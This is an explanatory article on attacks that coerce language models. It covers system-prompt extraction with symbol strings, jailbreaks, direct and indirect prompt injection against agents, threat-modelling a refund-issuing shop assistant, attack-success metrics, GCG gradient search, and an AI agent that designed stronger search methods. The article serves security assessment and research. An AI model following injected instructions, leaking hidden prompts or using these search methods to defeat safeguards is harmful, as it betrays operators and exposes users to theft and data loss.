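# Attacks that coerce language models into revealing or doing what they should not

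## What it means to coerce a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies train such models to be helpful and to refuse some requests, then build chatbots, search tools and software agents with them. Anyone who can give a model text can try to make it produce something its developers or operators ruled out, and the right text often works. Coercing a model means using the text it reads to make it produce an output or take an action the attacker wants, against its training or its instructions.

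In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B chat, a small conversational model with extensive safety tuning. They placed a set of instructions ahead of the conversation, including an order never to reveal them. Then they sent the model a message made of brackets, quotation marks and other symbols, with no letters. A person reading it would find no request, threat or trick, but the model responded by repeating its hidden instructions. The attack also worked on hidden instructions that hadn't been used to create it, and one such string scored 80% on the paper's measure of overlap with the hidden text.

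### How a model reads and writes

A model handles text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. Llama 2 has a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 of them, among them pieces of English words, Chinese characters and runs of punctuation. Given the text so far, which we can call *c*, the model computes a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(i \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

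The surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the earlier ones. An exponential is never zero, so in principle every continuation has a nonzero probability. In practice, rounding and sampling rules that discard the least likely tokens reduce many of these probabilities to zero. An attacker who can only send messages cannot directly control the model's internal workings, but does control part of *c*, which affects every score.

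A model's context window is all the text available to it when it writes its next token. In a commercial chatbot, the window usually begins with the system prompt, in which the operator tells the model what it is for and what it must not do. The user's messages and the model's replies follow, along with any web pages, files or emails that the application has fetched. Operators often want to keep the system prompt secret, since it may contain most of the work that went into the product. In the Llama case, the secret system prompt was in the same window as the string of symbols, so the attack only had to make the model copy text it already had.

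Special tokens called role tags mark each part of the context window as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. Some models also have a tag for their own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the tags as a scheme of privilege. The system prompt's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should use a tool's output, such as a retrieved web page, as information without following any instructions in it.

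Both the ranking and the refusals come from training, not from the architecture. After pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, it will continue almost any document in the same manner. Developers then train it further, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model using people's judgements of sample answers. After enough of this training, the model's likely continuation is to follow the instruction in most requests and to refuse harmful ones. A model trained in this second stage is called an aligned model. The training works by shifting the scores in the formula above. Unless the operator adds a separate filter, nothing checks the next token against a list of rules before the model outputs it.

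### Instructions and data in one stream

Most software keeps commands separate from the data they operate on. Attackers long exploited software that did not. In an SQL injection, for instance, a visitor types SQL code into a web form and the database executes it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text separately from the command so that the database can never interpret it as one.

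A language model does not distinguish between data and instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this the main point of a warning to security professionals in December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C writes that inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'". The system prompt, the user's question and a stranger's web page arrive as one sequence, and the role tags are further tokens in that sequence. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency likewise writes that generative models "combine the data and instruction channels" (NIST, 2025).

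Developers try to teach models to distinguish instructions from data by training them to give the operator's instructions priority over anything in a document that resembles an instruction, and by wrapping outside text in markers. David C describes such methods as laying a concept of instruction and data over a technology that does not have one. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines this separation for models that answer a single prompt and gives a way to estimate it from a model's outputs alone. The markers work less well than their designers intended because, as Ye and colleagues found, models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds.

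### Names for the attacks

Several overlapping terms are in use, and security people have argued about them for years.

The oldest term is *adversarial example*. Researchers first used it for inputs to other kinds of machine-learning system, such as an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it. Loosely, it covers any input that an adversary designs to make a model misbehave. Geiping and colleagues also describe a stricter sense, in which the input would never fool a human and no human could predict what the model will do with it. The string of symbols meets both conditions, but a persuasive lie doesn't because it could fool a human too.

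A *jailbreak* makes a model give content that it was trained to refuse for safety. *Prompt injection* plants instructions in text that an application passes to its model. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, and Willison (2024) complained that people kept using the term for jailbreaks. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, reproduces his test, under which an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt that its developer wrote.

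An injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in a web page, an email, a file or the output of a tool, so that the attacker never needs to use the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat. It showed that text on a web page could steer the model reading the page even when the text was invisible to the human visitor. The victim of an indirect injection is often the user, who has only asked for a summary.

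David C's example is a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. Small changes to the attack on such a tool change its name:

| What happens | What to call it |
|---|---|
| A candidate hides a sentence in his CV that tells the model to approve him, and it does | Indirect prompt injection |
| A recruiter types a message that makes the model drop the operator's scoring rules | Direct prompt injection |
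| A recruiter uses a role-play to get dangerous instructions that the model's safety training tells it to refuse | Jailbreak; also a direct prompt injection if the role-play works by overriding the system prompt |
| A candidate hides the same role-play in his CV, and the dangerous instructions turn up in the recruiter's report | Jailbreak delivered by indirect prompt injection |
| A candidate hides a string of symbols that a search program has found, and the model approves him | Indirect prompt injection, and an adversarial example in the strict sense |

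Every row is a case of coercion. The rows differ in who supplies the text, which restraint fails, and whether the text means anything to a person. Because these differences are separate, one attack can have two or three names.

Some attacks are still hard to classify. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which someone copies a passage containing a hidden instruction from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot. The attacker wrote the instruction, but the model receives it tagged as the user's input. NIST's terminology is not quite consistent either. It defines a jailbreak as something the system's primary user does, then lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection, where the attacker is a third party. For someone testing a product, the label matters less than where hostile text can enter and what the model does after reading it, two facts the label tends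 to obscure.

### What the attacker knows

Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training. They can run the model on their own machine and calculate how each change to their text would alter the probability of the answer they want. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Some services offer an intermediate level of access by returning token probabilities along with the text, which lets an attacker measure how changes to the input affect those probabilities.

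Geiping and colleagues found their attacks with a white-box method, an automatic search that uses the model's internals. They ran it on models whose weights are public, which is a fair test for the many companies that run such models. It seems to be weaker evidence about closed commercial models, whose weights an attacker cannot get.

Text that works as an attack on one model sometimes works on another, which narrows the gap between attackers who can see a model's internals and those who cannot. For this reason, NIST treats openly available models as a workable base for attacks on closed ones. The usual method is to search on several open models together and keep text that works on all of them, which takes far more computing. Geiping and colleagues did not do this, and they attacked no system in production. They judge the remaining step to be small but did not measure it. Black-box attackers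 can also write instructions in ordinary language, without any search, as Greshake and colleagues did when they planted instructions for Bing's chatbot. The hidden sentence in the CV is also ordinary language.

### Whether a model can be confined

By early 2024 most research on attacking language models concerned jailbreaks. Geiping and colleagues set out to show the range of other attacks that were possible, and grouped their attacks by what the attacker gains. They made models reveal hidden text, mislead users with false links and promises, run on at great length, and stop abruptly. They also raised the broader question of whether a language model can be confined at all, or whether users who are allowed to enter free text can make it do anything it is technically capable of.

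Geiping and colleagues base their work on a 2023 theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues, who proved, under certain assumptions, that any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be brought out by some sufficiently long prompt, even after alignment training. This matters because, as the formula for next-token probabilities shows, training can make a behaviour very unlikely but seldom makes it impossible. The proof does not guarantee that anyone can find the prompt, or that it will fit in the context window.

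The closest thing to a direct test of coercion in the paper used a string of random digits that Llama 2 7B chat never produced in ordinary conversation. The researchers searched for text that would force the model to write the string. With 256 tokens of gibberish in the user's message, it did so every time. Because the digits are harmless, a gap in what the model learned about right and wrong can't explain the result.

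The paper appeared as a preprint on arXiv in February 2024, and Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) is the version from a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Workshops generally review submissions more lightly than the conference itself. Most of the experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which the researchers picked partly because it was quick to attack, with some checks on larger and related models. Several attacks failed, including those built only from invisible characters. The "almost anything" in the title therefore generalises from a wide sample of successes on a few models that are now old. Newer models resist cruder attacks. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested followed it at most 2% of the time, although adding forged reasoning to the command raised the figure to between 56%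 and 70%.

Geiping and colleagues conclude that any output a model generates from user input must be treated as insecure for now, and that "there might be no fix for this". Later opinion has moved towards this view. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a fix like the one for SQL injection, and advises against using a language model in any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. According to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), the prevailing view among security researchers is that prompt injection cannot be prevented. None of this proves that future models cannot be secured, but anyone deploying a current model would be unwise to assume that these attacks can be prevented.

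The harm from coercing a language model depends on what the model is connected to. If a chatbot can only return text to the person who typed the message, the worst result is that this person reads something he was not supposed to have, or uses the service for something unrelated to its purpose, such as getting a travel-booking chatbot to write his homework. If an assistant can read and send email, Geiping and colleagues describe how a hostile message could make it copy the whole inbox to the sender and then delete the evidence. The attacker needs no password, because the assistant already has access and acts on his behalf. Security engineers call a program in that position a confused deputy, and David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable" one. He estimates the possible damage as whatever the attacker could do with direct control of the model's tools.

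People are already trying this on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that scans by Google and the security company Forcepoint found pages with hidden instructions for AI agents that read them. Many were pranks. Others told the agent to hand over access keys or delete the user's files, and one contained a complete PayPal transaction for agents that can make payments. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, though neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

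## Deciding what to test and how to count success

Anyone who tests a system for coercion first has to decide which attacker to imitate. A model that holds up against a bored customer may fail against someone who can plant text in the pages it reads. The assessor therefore starts with a written specification, which has four entries:

- who can put text into the context window, and by which channel
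- what the attacker wants
- what access the attacker has to the model
- what the attack text may look like, if a person must paste it in or overlook it

In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) ask researchers to report much the same things with every evaluation. They argue that comparisons between defences are misleading without this information.

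### A shop assistant as an example

An invented online shop uses an assistant to answer customers' emails. The assistant runs on a commercial model whose weights are secret. It can look up any order by its number, read the reviews on the shop's website, send replies, and issue refunds of up to £200 to any bank account given in the email. Staff do not check refunds before they go out. The assessor has to test the system as it stands, even though a careful designer would remove some of these powers.

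Text can reach this assistant in two main ways. Anyone can email it, which allows direct injection. Anyone with an account can also post a review, which allows indirect injection because the assistant may read the review while answering somebody else.

Access is black-box on both channels, but the attacker who sends emails can read each reply and adjust the next attempt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat this adaptive attacker separately from the ordinary user and list query limits among the defences against him. The reviewer learns less because the replies go to other people, unless he also writes in as a customer and asks about the product.

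The fourth entry differs between the channels. Nobody reads an email before the assistant does, so the text can be anything, including a string of symbols. A review has to avoid raising suspicion among other shoppers and perhaps a moderator. Geiping and colleagues express such limits as a constraint set, the list of tokens an attack may use. Of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, 25,420 consist only of ASCII characters (roughly, those on an English keyboard), 700 are Chinese and 64 are invisible. The researchers used the Chinese set for one attack because someone who can't read Chinese might paste the text into a chatbot and ask for a translation. An assessor who tries only readable English on the shop's email channel is simulating a weaker attacker than the real one.

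With the entries filled in, the assessor can rank the attacker's aims by what the shop stands to lose:

| Rank | What the attacker wants | Channel | What the text may look like | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refunds that nobody is owed | Email | Anything | £200 each; a hundred emails overnight, each with a different order number, would cost £20,000 |
| 2 | Other customers' names, addresses and orders | Email | Anything | The customer records, one order at a time, with legal costs to follow |
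| 3 | A false link in replies to other customers | Review | A plausible review, or text that readers can't see | Customers' card details, stolen in the shop's name |
| 4 | Replies that run on without end | Email or review | Depends on the channel | A larger bill for the model and slower service |
| 5 | Replies that stop at once | Review | A plausible review, or text that readers can't see | Unanswered questions about one product |
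| 6 | Forbidden content | Email | Anything | An embarrassing screenshot, since only the attacker gets the reply |

The table leaves out the system prompt because the prompt's value to an attacker depends on what the shop put in it. General guidance on tone is of little use. The exact rules for granting refunds would help the attacker with the first row, and a password would need its own row.

Jailbreaks come last here, although they dominate the research. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly give a public chatbot without tools medium priority and an agent that handles email high priority. They propose a risk score based on exposure, the attacker's feasibility, impact, the maturity of the defences, and how well the organisation could reconstruct an incident. They don't say how to combine the five, so the score is a list of things to consider. The table ranks by impact alone. If the refund attack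 turned out to work once in a thousand emails and the attack on customer records nearly every time, the attack on records should move to the top.

### How researchers classify the attacker's aims

An assessor who writes such a list from scratch will probably forget something, so published taxonomies are a useful check. Geiping and colleagues group attacks into extraction, misdirection, denial of service, control and jailbreaks. They use "control" narrowly, to mean forcing the model to produce the special token that ends its reply.

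In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks derive four targets from STRIDE, an established checklist of threats to software. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang instead place each attack at one or more of eight stages in a system's life, from collecting training data to maintaining the finished product, and record which of eight security objectives it harms. Their survey therefore includes poisoned training data and tampered model files, which are serious threats but not coercion, because they change the model itself.

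| Aim in Geiping and colleagues | Target in Iyer and colleagues | Main objectives harmed, in the terms of Hashemi Natanzi and Tang |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Information exfiltration | Confidentiality, privacy |
| Misdirection | Safety and alignment bypass if the harm is text; system and tool hijacking if the model acts | Integrity, safety, agency control |
| Denial of service | Service disruption | Availability |
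| Control (a forced stop) | Service disruption | Availability |
| Jailbreak | Safety and alignment bypass | Safety, integrity |

The 2026 works have no separate category for misdirection or control, so their places in the table follow from the newer definitions. Misdirection falls into two categories because Iyer and colleagues consistently classify attacks by what counts as success. An attack that succeeds when the model outputs harmful text is a safety bypass, and one that succeeds only when the model takes an action, such as calling a tool or writing a file, is a hijacking. Content filters are the natural defence against safety bypasses, while hijacking calls for limits on what the model may do.

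The rule is useful for the shop. Geiping and colleagues got a simulated car dealer's chatbot to promise a refund that its instructions forbade, but the chatbot could not pay anyone. If the shop's assistant makes the same promise, a customer may have a complaint, but if it calls the refund tool, the shop has paid out the money.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

Most assessors would rather use an existing test than write one. A benchmark is a published set of test cases with a scoring rule, which lets different people compare models on the same terms. Iyer and colleagues investigated which attacks the public benchmarks cover.

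The researchers began with 932 papers from 2023 to 2026, taken from a database of research on language-model security. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract every attack that works on a model already in use. This produced 6,366 mentions, which they reduced to 2,521 distinct attacks by merging duplicates. One method, GCG, had appeared under 29 names. They sorted the attacks into a taxonomy of 507 types, including 106 that no paper in the collection mentioned but that they added because the threats seemed possible. People checked 200 of the model's classifications and found 92% correct.

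Next, the researchers drew a grid with the four targets in the table above as rows and six techniques as columns. Each technique is defined by the defence it bypasses. For example, obfuscation bypasses input filters, and persuasion bypasses alignment training. Finally, the researchers read the documentation of six benchmarks and marked by hand the cells each one tests.

The six benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. HarmBench, a large collection of jailbreak tests, covers four, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents with tools, both cover the other two: indirect injection to hijack the agent and to steal information. The remaining three benchmarks test jailbreaks and add no new cells. None of the six benchmarks covers service disruption, attacks that work on a model's internals, or indirect injection to produce forbidden content.

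The 25% figure counts every cell equally. If cells are weighted by the number of attack types they contain, coverage rises to about 80%, because safety bypass alone accounts for 377 of the 507 types. Iyer and colleagues reject that weighting, arguing that it measures what researchers like to study. That objection is fair, but there is no evidence that equal weighting matches the real threats either. The grid's taxonomy also lists no attacks in the cell for stealing information by indirect injection, even though two benchmarks test for them.

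*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a benchmark, b3, that includes denial of service among its six attack objectives, so the claim that service disruption lacks any standardised test is too strong. The audit did not include b3, and the six benchmarks it did cover have a clear gap. If the shop ran all six, it would learn a good deal about the last row of its table and nothing about the two rows above it.

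The b3 benchmark is also a good template for a home-made test. Each of its test cases is a "threat snapshot", which freezes an agent just before the model produces its next output. A snapshot records everything in the context window, the attacker's objective, where the attack text goes, and a rule for scoring the output. The shop could write one for each row of its table. Snapshots don't capture how likely the assistant is to retrieve a poisoned review, so the shop would have to measure that separately.

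### What counts as a success

Almost every study reports an attack success rate, but studies calculate it in quite different ways. It is not always simply the fraction of attacks that worked.

Geiping and colleagues measure text. For each attack they sample 50 completions, work out how much of the target each one reproduces, and take the average. If $o_i$ is the share of the target that appears in completion $i$, then

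$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} o_i$$

An average score does not show whether an attack sometimes gets the whole target or always gets part of it, so an assessor should also give the share of runs that reached the full target or passed a stated threshold. For example, over 50 runs, one attack might produce the whole target 25 times and none of it 25 times, while another produces half of it every time. Both score 50%. If the target is a command to refund £200, the first attack costs the shop £5,000 and the second costs nothing, because half a command does not work. If the target is a confidential document, the second attack could be more worrying, because a single email reliably gets half of it.

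Bazinska and colleagues also average their scores. They score each output between 0 and 1, repeat every attack five times, and average over repeats, attacks and snapshots. They collected the attacks through an online game in which a score above 75 out of 100 counted as a win, and 10,935 of 194,331 attacks won. The result depends heavily on the strength of the attacks. The 210 attacks chosen for the benchmark averaged 0.56, while the weaker ones released to the public averaged 0.18. A low score may therefore mean only that the tester used weak attacks.

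For agents, the natural measure of success is completed actions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include an "unsafe action rate" in their measures for whole systems, and point out that a jailbreak producing unsafe text is not equivalent to an agent sending an unauthorised email. Conversely, a model may quietly alter a database query while writing nothing objectionable. "Completed" also needs a definition. In an example from Bazinska and colleagues, an attacker tries to make a coding assistant add a malicious package to a program, and the attack counts as successful even if the assistant has only planned to add it. That is a reasonable test of the model, but it overstates the damage if a later check would have stopped the installation.

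Other studies give the attacker several attempts and count a success if any of them works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this can badly distort a comparison. They re-examined a study that reported 89% success for a new jailbreak on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG. The study had kept the best of 392 responses to each harmful request for the new jailbreak, but allowed GCG only one. A request that works one time in a hundred has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Both percentages were calculated per harmful request, not per attempt, so readers could not tell from them that the number of attempts differed.

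Someone or something also has to decide whether each response is a success. This judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model, and its mistakes bias the rate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate will be

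$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that an attack beats exactly half the time, with a judge that labels about 80% of the responses from each correctly. The measured success rates can still differ, because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. If it recognises 90% of successes on one system but also counts 30% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 60%. If those shares are 76% and 16% on the other, the measured rate is 46%. Gibberish attacks may make this worse, since they can confuse a model into rambling answers that some judges mistake for compliance.

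Even with a perfect judge, a test can mislead if its requests are ones a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through one set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they thought only one clearly did. A model that answers such questions gets a high attack success rate even though it has done nothing wrong.

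The shop can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing outcomes that a computer can check; only forbidden content still requires a judge. For refunds, the assessor checks the payment records of a test account. For customer data, he adds an invented customer to the database and searches the replies for her address. He can also search the replies for a false link, and an early stop shows up as an empty reply. For endless replies, he records the number of tokens, the time taken and the cost of each email. Iyer and colleagues recommend that he also state the attacker's budget, for instance in queries per minute.

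## How attack text is searched for, and where the search fails

Once an assessor has specified the attacker's goal and allowed tokens, finding an attack becomes a search problem. Geiping and colleagues use the same formulation for their attacks, whether the goal is to make the model leak a prompt or promise a refund.

They cut the text into four parts. The context before the attack is $c_S$, the attack text is $x$, the context after it is $c_E$, and the target is $t$. Take the poisoned review at the online shop. Here $c_S$ holds the assistant's instructions, the customer's email and any reviews that come earlier in the list. The later reviews and the role tags that open the model's reply make up $c_E$, and $t$ is the false link. The attacker controls only $x$, and each of its $n$ tokens must come from the constraint set $X$. The best attack text is then

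$$x^* \in \underset{x \in X^n}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{(c_S,\,c_E,\,t)\sim C}\left[\mathcal{L}(c_S \oplus x \oplus c_E \oplus t)\right]$$

The sign ⊕ joins pieces of text end to end, and "arg min" picks out the text that makes the expression smallest. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that is high when the model is unlikely to write the target. For most attacks it is the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

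$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(t \mid c_S \oplus x \oplus c_E) = -\sum_{i} \log p(t_i \mid c_S \oplus x \oplus c_E \oplus t_{<i})$$

Here $t_{<i}$ means the target tokens before the *i*-th. The logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum. A target the model is certain to write has a loss of 0. At a probability of 1% the loss is 4.6, and at one in a million it is 13.8.

The remaining symbol, $\mathbb{E}$, is an average over contexts drawn from a distribution $C$, and this averaging can make an attack universal. A search that uses a single fixed context can find text that works only beside those exact words. The reviewer at the shop doesn't know which customer will trigger his review or what she will ask, so he would have to collect many plausible emails and look for text with a low average loss across them. Text that exploits an oddity of one email lowers the average only slightly,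 so the search favours text that works beside most of the emails, and often beside new ones too. Geiping and colleagues draw 8 to 32 contexts at each step.

The target can also vary with the context. In attacks meant to make a model leak its system prompt, the target was whichever system prompt had been drawn, so the attack text couldn't simply contain the answer.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built universal jailbreaks by starting with one harmful request and adding the next only when the attack text worked on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than using every request from the start. Attack text they found using 25 requests made Llama 2 7B chat attempt 84% of 100 new requests.

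Zou and colleagues search for text that makes the model open its answer by agreeing to the request and restating it. A model that has written such an opening tends to carry on with the content. They don't target a full set of harmful instructions because many different answers would do, and searching for one exact wording would be needlessly hard. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) makes a similar choice for agents with tools. Its target is a sentence in which the model agrees to act, rather than the code of the tool call, which is long and can break if one character is wrong. In a small comparison, targeting the sentence worked better.

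### Greedy coordinate gradient

There are too many possible attack texts to try them all. If the attack is 256 tokens long and uses only Llama 2's ASCII tokens, the number of possible texts has 1,128 digits. There are about 6.5 million ways to change just one token of such a text.

GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, is the method that Zou and colleagues introduced and that Geiping and colleagues use for most of their attacks. It narrows the choice with the model's gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if the attacker could nudge each input number slightly. The computation represents each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. The gradient has a slope for every entry in the list, so one calculation gives a rough estimate for every substitute at every position. Each step of the search then goes as follows:

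1. For each position in the attack text, list the *k* substitutes with the most promising slopes.
2. Draw *B* single-token changes at random from these shortlists.
3. Run the model on each of the *B* changed texts and calculate its actual loss.
4. Keep the text with the lowest loss and begin again from there.

The exact evaluation in the third step is necessary because estimates based on the slopes are often wrong. A slope describes the effect of a tiny change, but swapping a token replaces one whole entry with another, and the loss can curve in between.

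An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens, A to E, and the attack text is "A B" with a loss of 4.0, so that the target has a probability of 1.8%. Let *k* be 2 and *B* be 3. There are eight possible swaps:

| New text | Loss predicted from the gradient | Actual loss | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| C B | 2.0 | 4.6 | Shortlists, draws and rejects it |
| D B | 2.9 | 2.7 | Shortlists, draws and keeps it |
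| B B | 3.6 | 3.9 | Leaves it off the shortlist |
| E B | 4.4 | 4.5 | Leaves it off the shortlist |
| A A | 3.1 | 3.5 | Shortlists, draws and rejects it |
| A C | 3.4 | 3.0 | Shortlists it but doesn't draw it |
| A E | 4.2 | 4.1 | Leaves it off the shortlist |
| A D | 4.3 | 2.4 | Leaves it off the shortlist |

The gradient ranked "C B" highest, but that swap would have cut the target's probability to 1%. The search checks the real losses, so it picks "D B" instead and raises the probability to 6.7%. It still misses the best swap, "A D", because the gradient's prediction for that swap was poor. The method makes up for such misses by taking many steps. As Zou and colleagues wrote it, the algorithm adopts the best text in each batch even when that text is worse than the current one, so the loss can rise for a while.

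Geiping and colleagues test 512 candidates per step and run 500 to 3,000 steps, depending on the difficulty of the problem, for a total of between 256,000 and about 1.5 million candidate texts. When the contexts vary, the program has to test each candidate in every context of the batch, so the longest search with 32 contexts would need some 49 million evaluations. Even so, each step tests fewer than 1% of the 65,536 changes on the shortlists, which hold 256 substitutes for each of 256 positions. The researchers saved time by storing the model's intermediate results for the unchanging text before the attack. With this and other optimizations, they could attack the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a single modest-sized graphics card.

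GCG draws substitutes at random from all positions, which makes a large difference. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, picks one position in advance and tries substitutes only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of candidates per step and tried to make Llama 2 7B chat output exact harmful sentences. GCG succeeded for 57% of the sentences and AutoPrompt for 3%.

Text found by the search can still fail when an attacker sends it. The search works on tokens, but the attacker sends characters, which the model's tokeniser may split into different tokens. Hofer and colleagues therefore discard any candidate whose tokens change when converted to characters and back. Geiping and colleagues mostly use ASCII tokens, which reduces the problem.

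### What the search can force

The clearest demonstration is the numbers test, in which Geiping and colleagues used 256 ASCII tokens to make Llama 2 7B chat write a fixed string of random digits every time. They got the same result from the 70-billion-parameter version, so being ten times larger did not protect the model. They also ran the test with narrower constraint sets. The table gives the score for one example string from each set, or a dash where the paper gives no example of this test.

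| Constraint set | Tokens in Llama 2 | What it contains | Numbers test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 32,000 | Everything | – |
| ASCII | 25,420 | Text from an English keyboard | 100% |
| ASCII without code | 24,021 | The same, minus brackets, dots and programming words | – |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | Other scripts and symbols | 100% |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | Punctuation, digits and symbols | 100% |
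| Chinese | 700 | Chinese characters | – |
| Characters | 94 | Single keyboard characters | 31% |
| Invisible | 64 | Characters that a screen doesn't show | – |
| Zalgo | 48 | Marks that pile up above and below letters | – |

The score is again an average share of the target, so 31% needn't mean that the whole number appeared in 31% of the runs.

These results suggest that filtering out strange characters is not a reliable way to stop attacks. A filter that removed every letter of the alphabet from incoming messages would still leave the attacker with 1,582 tokens, which are enough. Filtering also causes problems for honest users, since a shop can hardly refuse emails in Chinese. The search begins to struggle with the three smallest token sets, even though they leave plenty of texts to try. With just 48 tokens, the number of possible 256-token texts is 431 digits long.

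### Searches that failed

Geiping and colleagues could not make realistic attacks from invisible or Zalgo tokens. Their search also struggled to force a given response using only emoji, which was the hardest task in an earlier red-teaming contest. But people have written invisible instructions by hand, by encoding an ordinary sentence in characters that don't display. Invisible text would be especially dangerous in a shop review, because other customers wouldn't see it. The shop still has to strip out invisible characters, even though the search for invisible gibberish failed.

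In another search, researchers tried to stop Llama 2 from refusing harmful requests by looking for text that made each refusal on a list of typical ones unlikely. The search reached a low loss, but the model still refused, using Shakespearean English that was not on the list. For example, it told a user who wanted to take over a neighbour's webcam that "thou art but a scurvy knave".

Later methods pair the idea with a positive aim. According to *Claudini* (2026), which reimplements 33 published search methods, the original version of *TAO-Attack* (2026) lowers the probability of refusals while raising the probability of a compliant answer. That leaves less room for disguised refusals. Assessors should still read some of the outputs, because a falling loss can mean that the search has found a loophole in their definition of success.

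The most damaging idea on the list was to make the model's arithmetic overflow. A service may run its model in float16, a compact number format that can't go above about 65,500. If an attack could push a value inside the model past that limit, the calculation would break. Because providers process many users' messages together, one message might spoil the replies to everybody in the batch. The search never got the values high enough. The loss is also inherently numerically unstable, so the researchers suggest calculating it at a higher precision than the target model uses. A provider can easily guard against overflow, and it would be careless to rely on one failed attempt instead.

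Collision attacks, which search for gibberish that the model treats as some other piece of text, worked but had little use. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities for the two texts measures how closely they match, and is zero when the probabilities are identical. In one example, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 treated a garbled string as "Sam Altman" and told a joke about OpenAI's chief executive. An attacker could in principle use a collision to slip a forbidden word or a role tag past a filter. But collisions were harder to find and worked no better than searching directly for the desired behaviour.

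A successful search controls only the target text, not what the model writes next. After an attack forced one model to swear, the model asked the user why he was saying that. A false link from the shop's assistant would do less harm if the next sentence told the customer not to click on it. An attacker can lengthen the target to include what follows, but this makes the search harder.

None of these failures proves that an attack doesn't exist. The researchers mostly blame the search methods of the time, which have improved since.

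### An AI agent that improves the search

*Claudini* tests how much the search methods can still be improved. The researchers gave a coding agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, a library of the 33 published methods and their results. The agent reads the earlier results, writes a new search program rather than the attack text itself, runs the program on a graphics processor, and uses the outcome to plan the next version.

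The practice task resembles the numbers test. Each method had to make the model output ten random tokens using 15 attack tokens and no other context, and all methods had the same computing budget. Random targets prevent a method from succeeding by exploiting the meaning of the text. Over 100 experiments, the agent worked on three models of about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers moved it to the next model when its progress stalled.

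For a fair comparison, the researchers also tuned the best 25 older methods, using Optuna, a standard tuning program, to try 100 combinations of settings for each. By its sixth experiment the agent had beaten the best result from this tuning, and it eventually reached a loss ten times lower. On new targets and five models, two of which the agent had never used, its best methods had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned older method and 4.43 for GCG with its default settings.

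The agent's best method on average did worse than GCG on Llama 2 7B, with a loss of 4.49 compared with 4.15 for untuned GCG and 3.05 for tuned GCG. The results also vary a lot from one random target to the next. It's fair to say that the agent found better methods on the whole, but an assessor should still run several methods on his own model instead of trusting whichever one tops a ranking.

The researchers then tried the methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta trained specifically to ignore instructions in untrusted text. They used 50 ordinary instructions and put 20 tokens of attack text in the part of the input that the model should treat as data. The attack was meant to make the model output a single fixed word. The agent's best method succeeded every time, against 82% for the best tuned older method, although the agent had never practised on this model or on prompt injection.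 A test with older methods would therefore have made the model look safer than it is. But forcing one word is much easier than making an agent issue a refund, so the result doesn't show that an attacker can make Meta-SecAlign do anything he likes.

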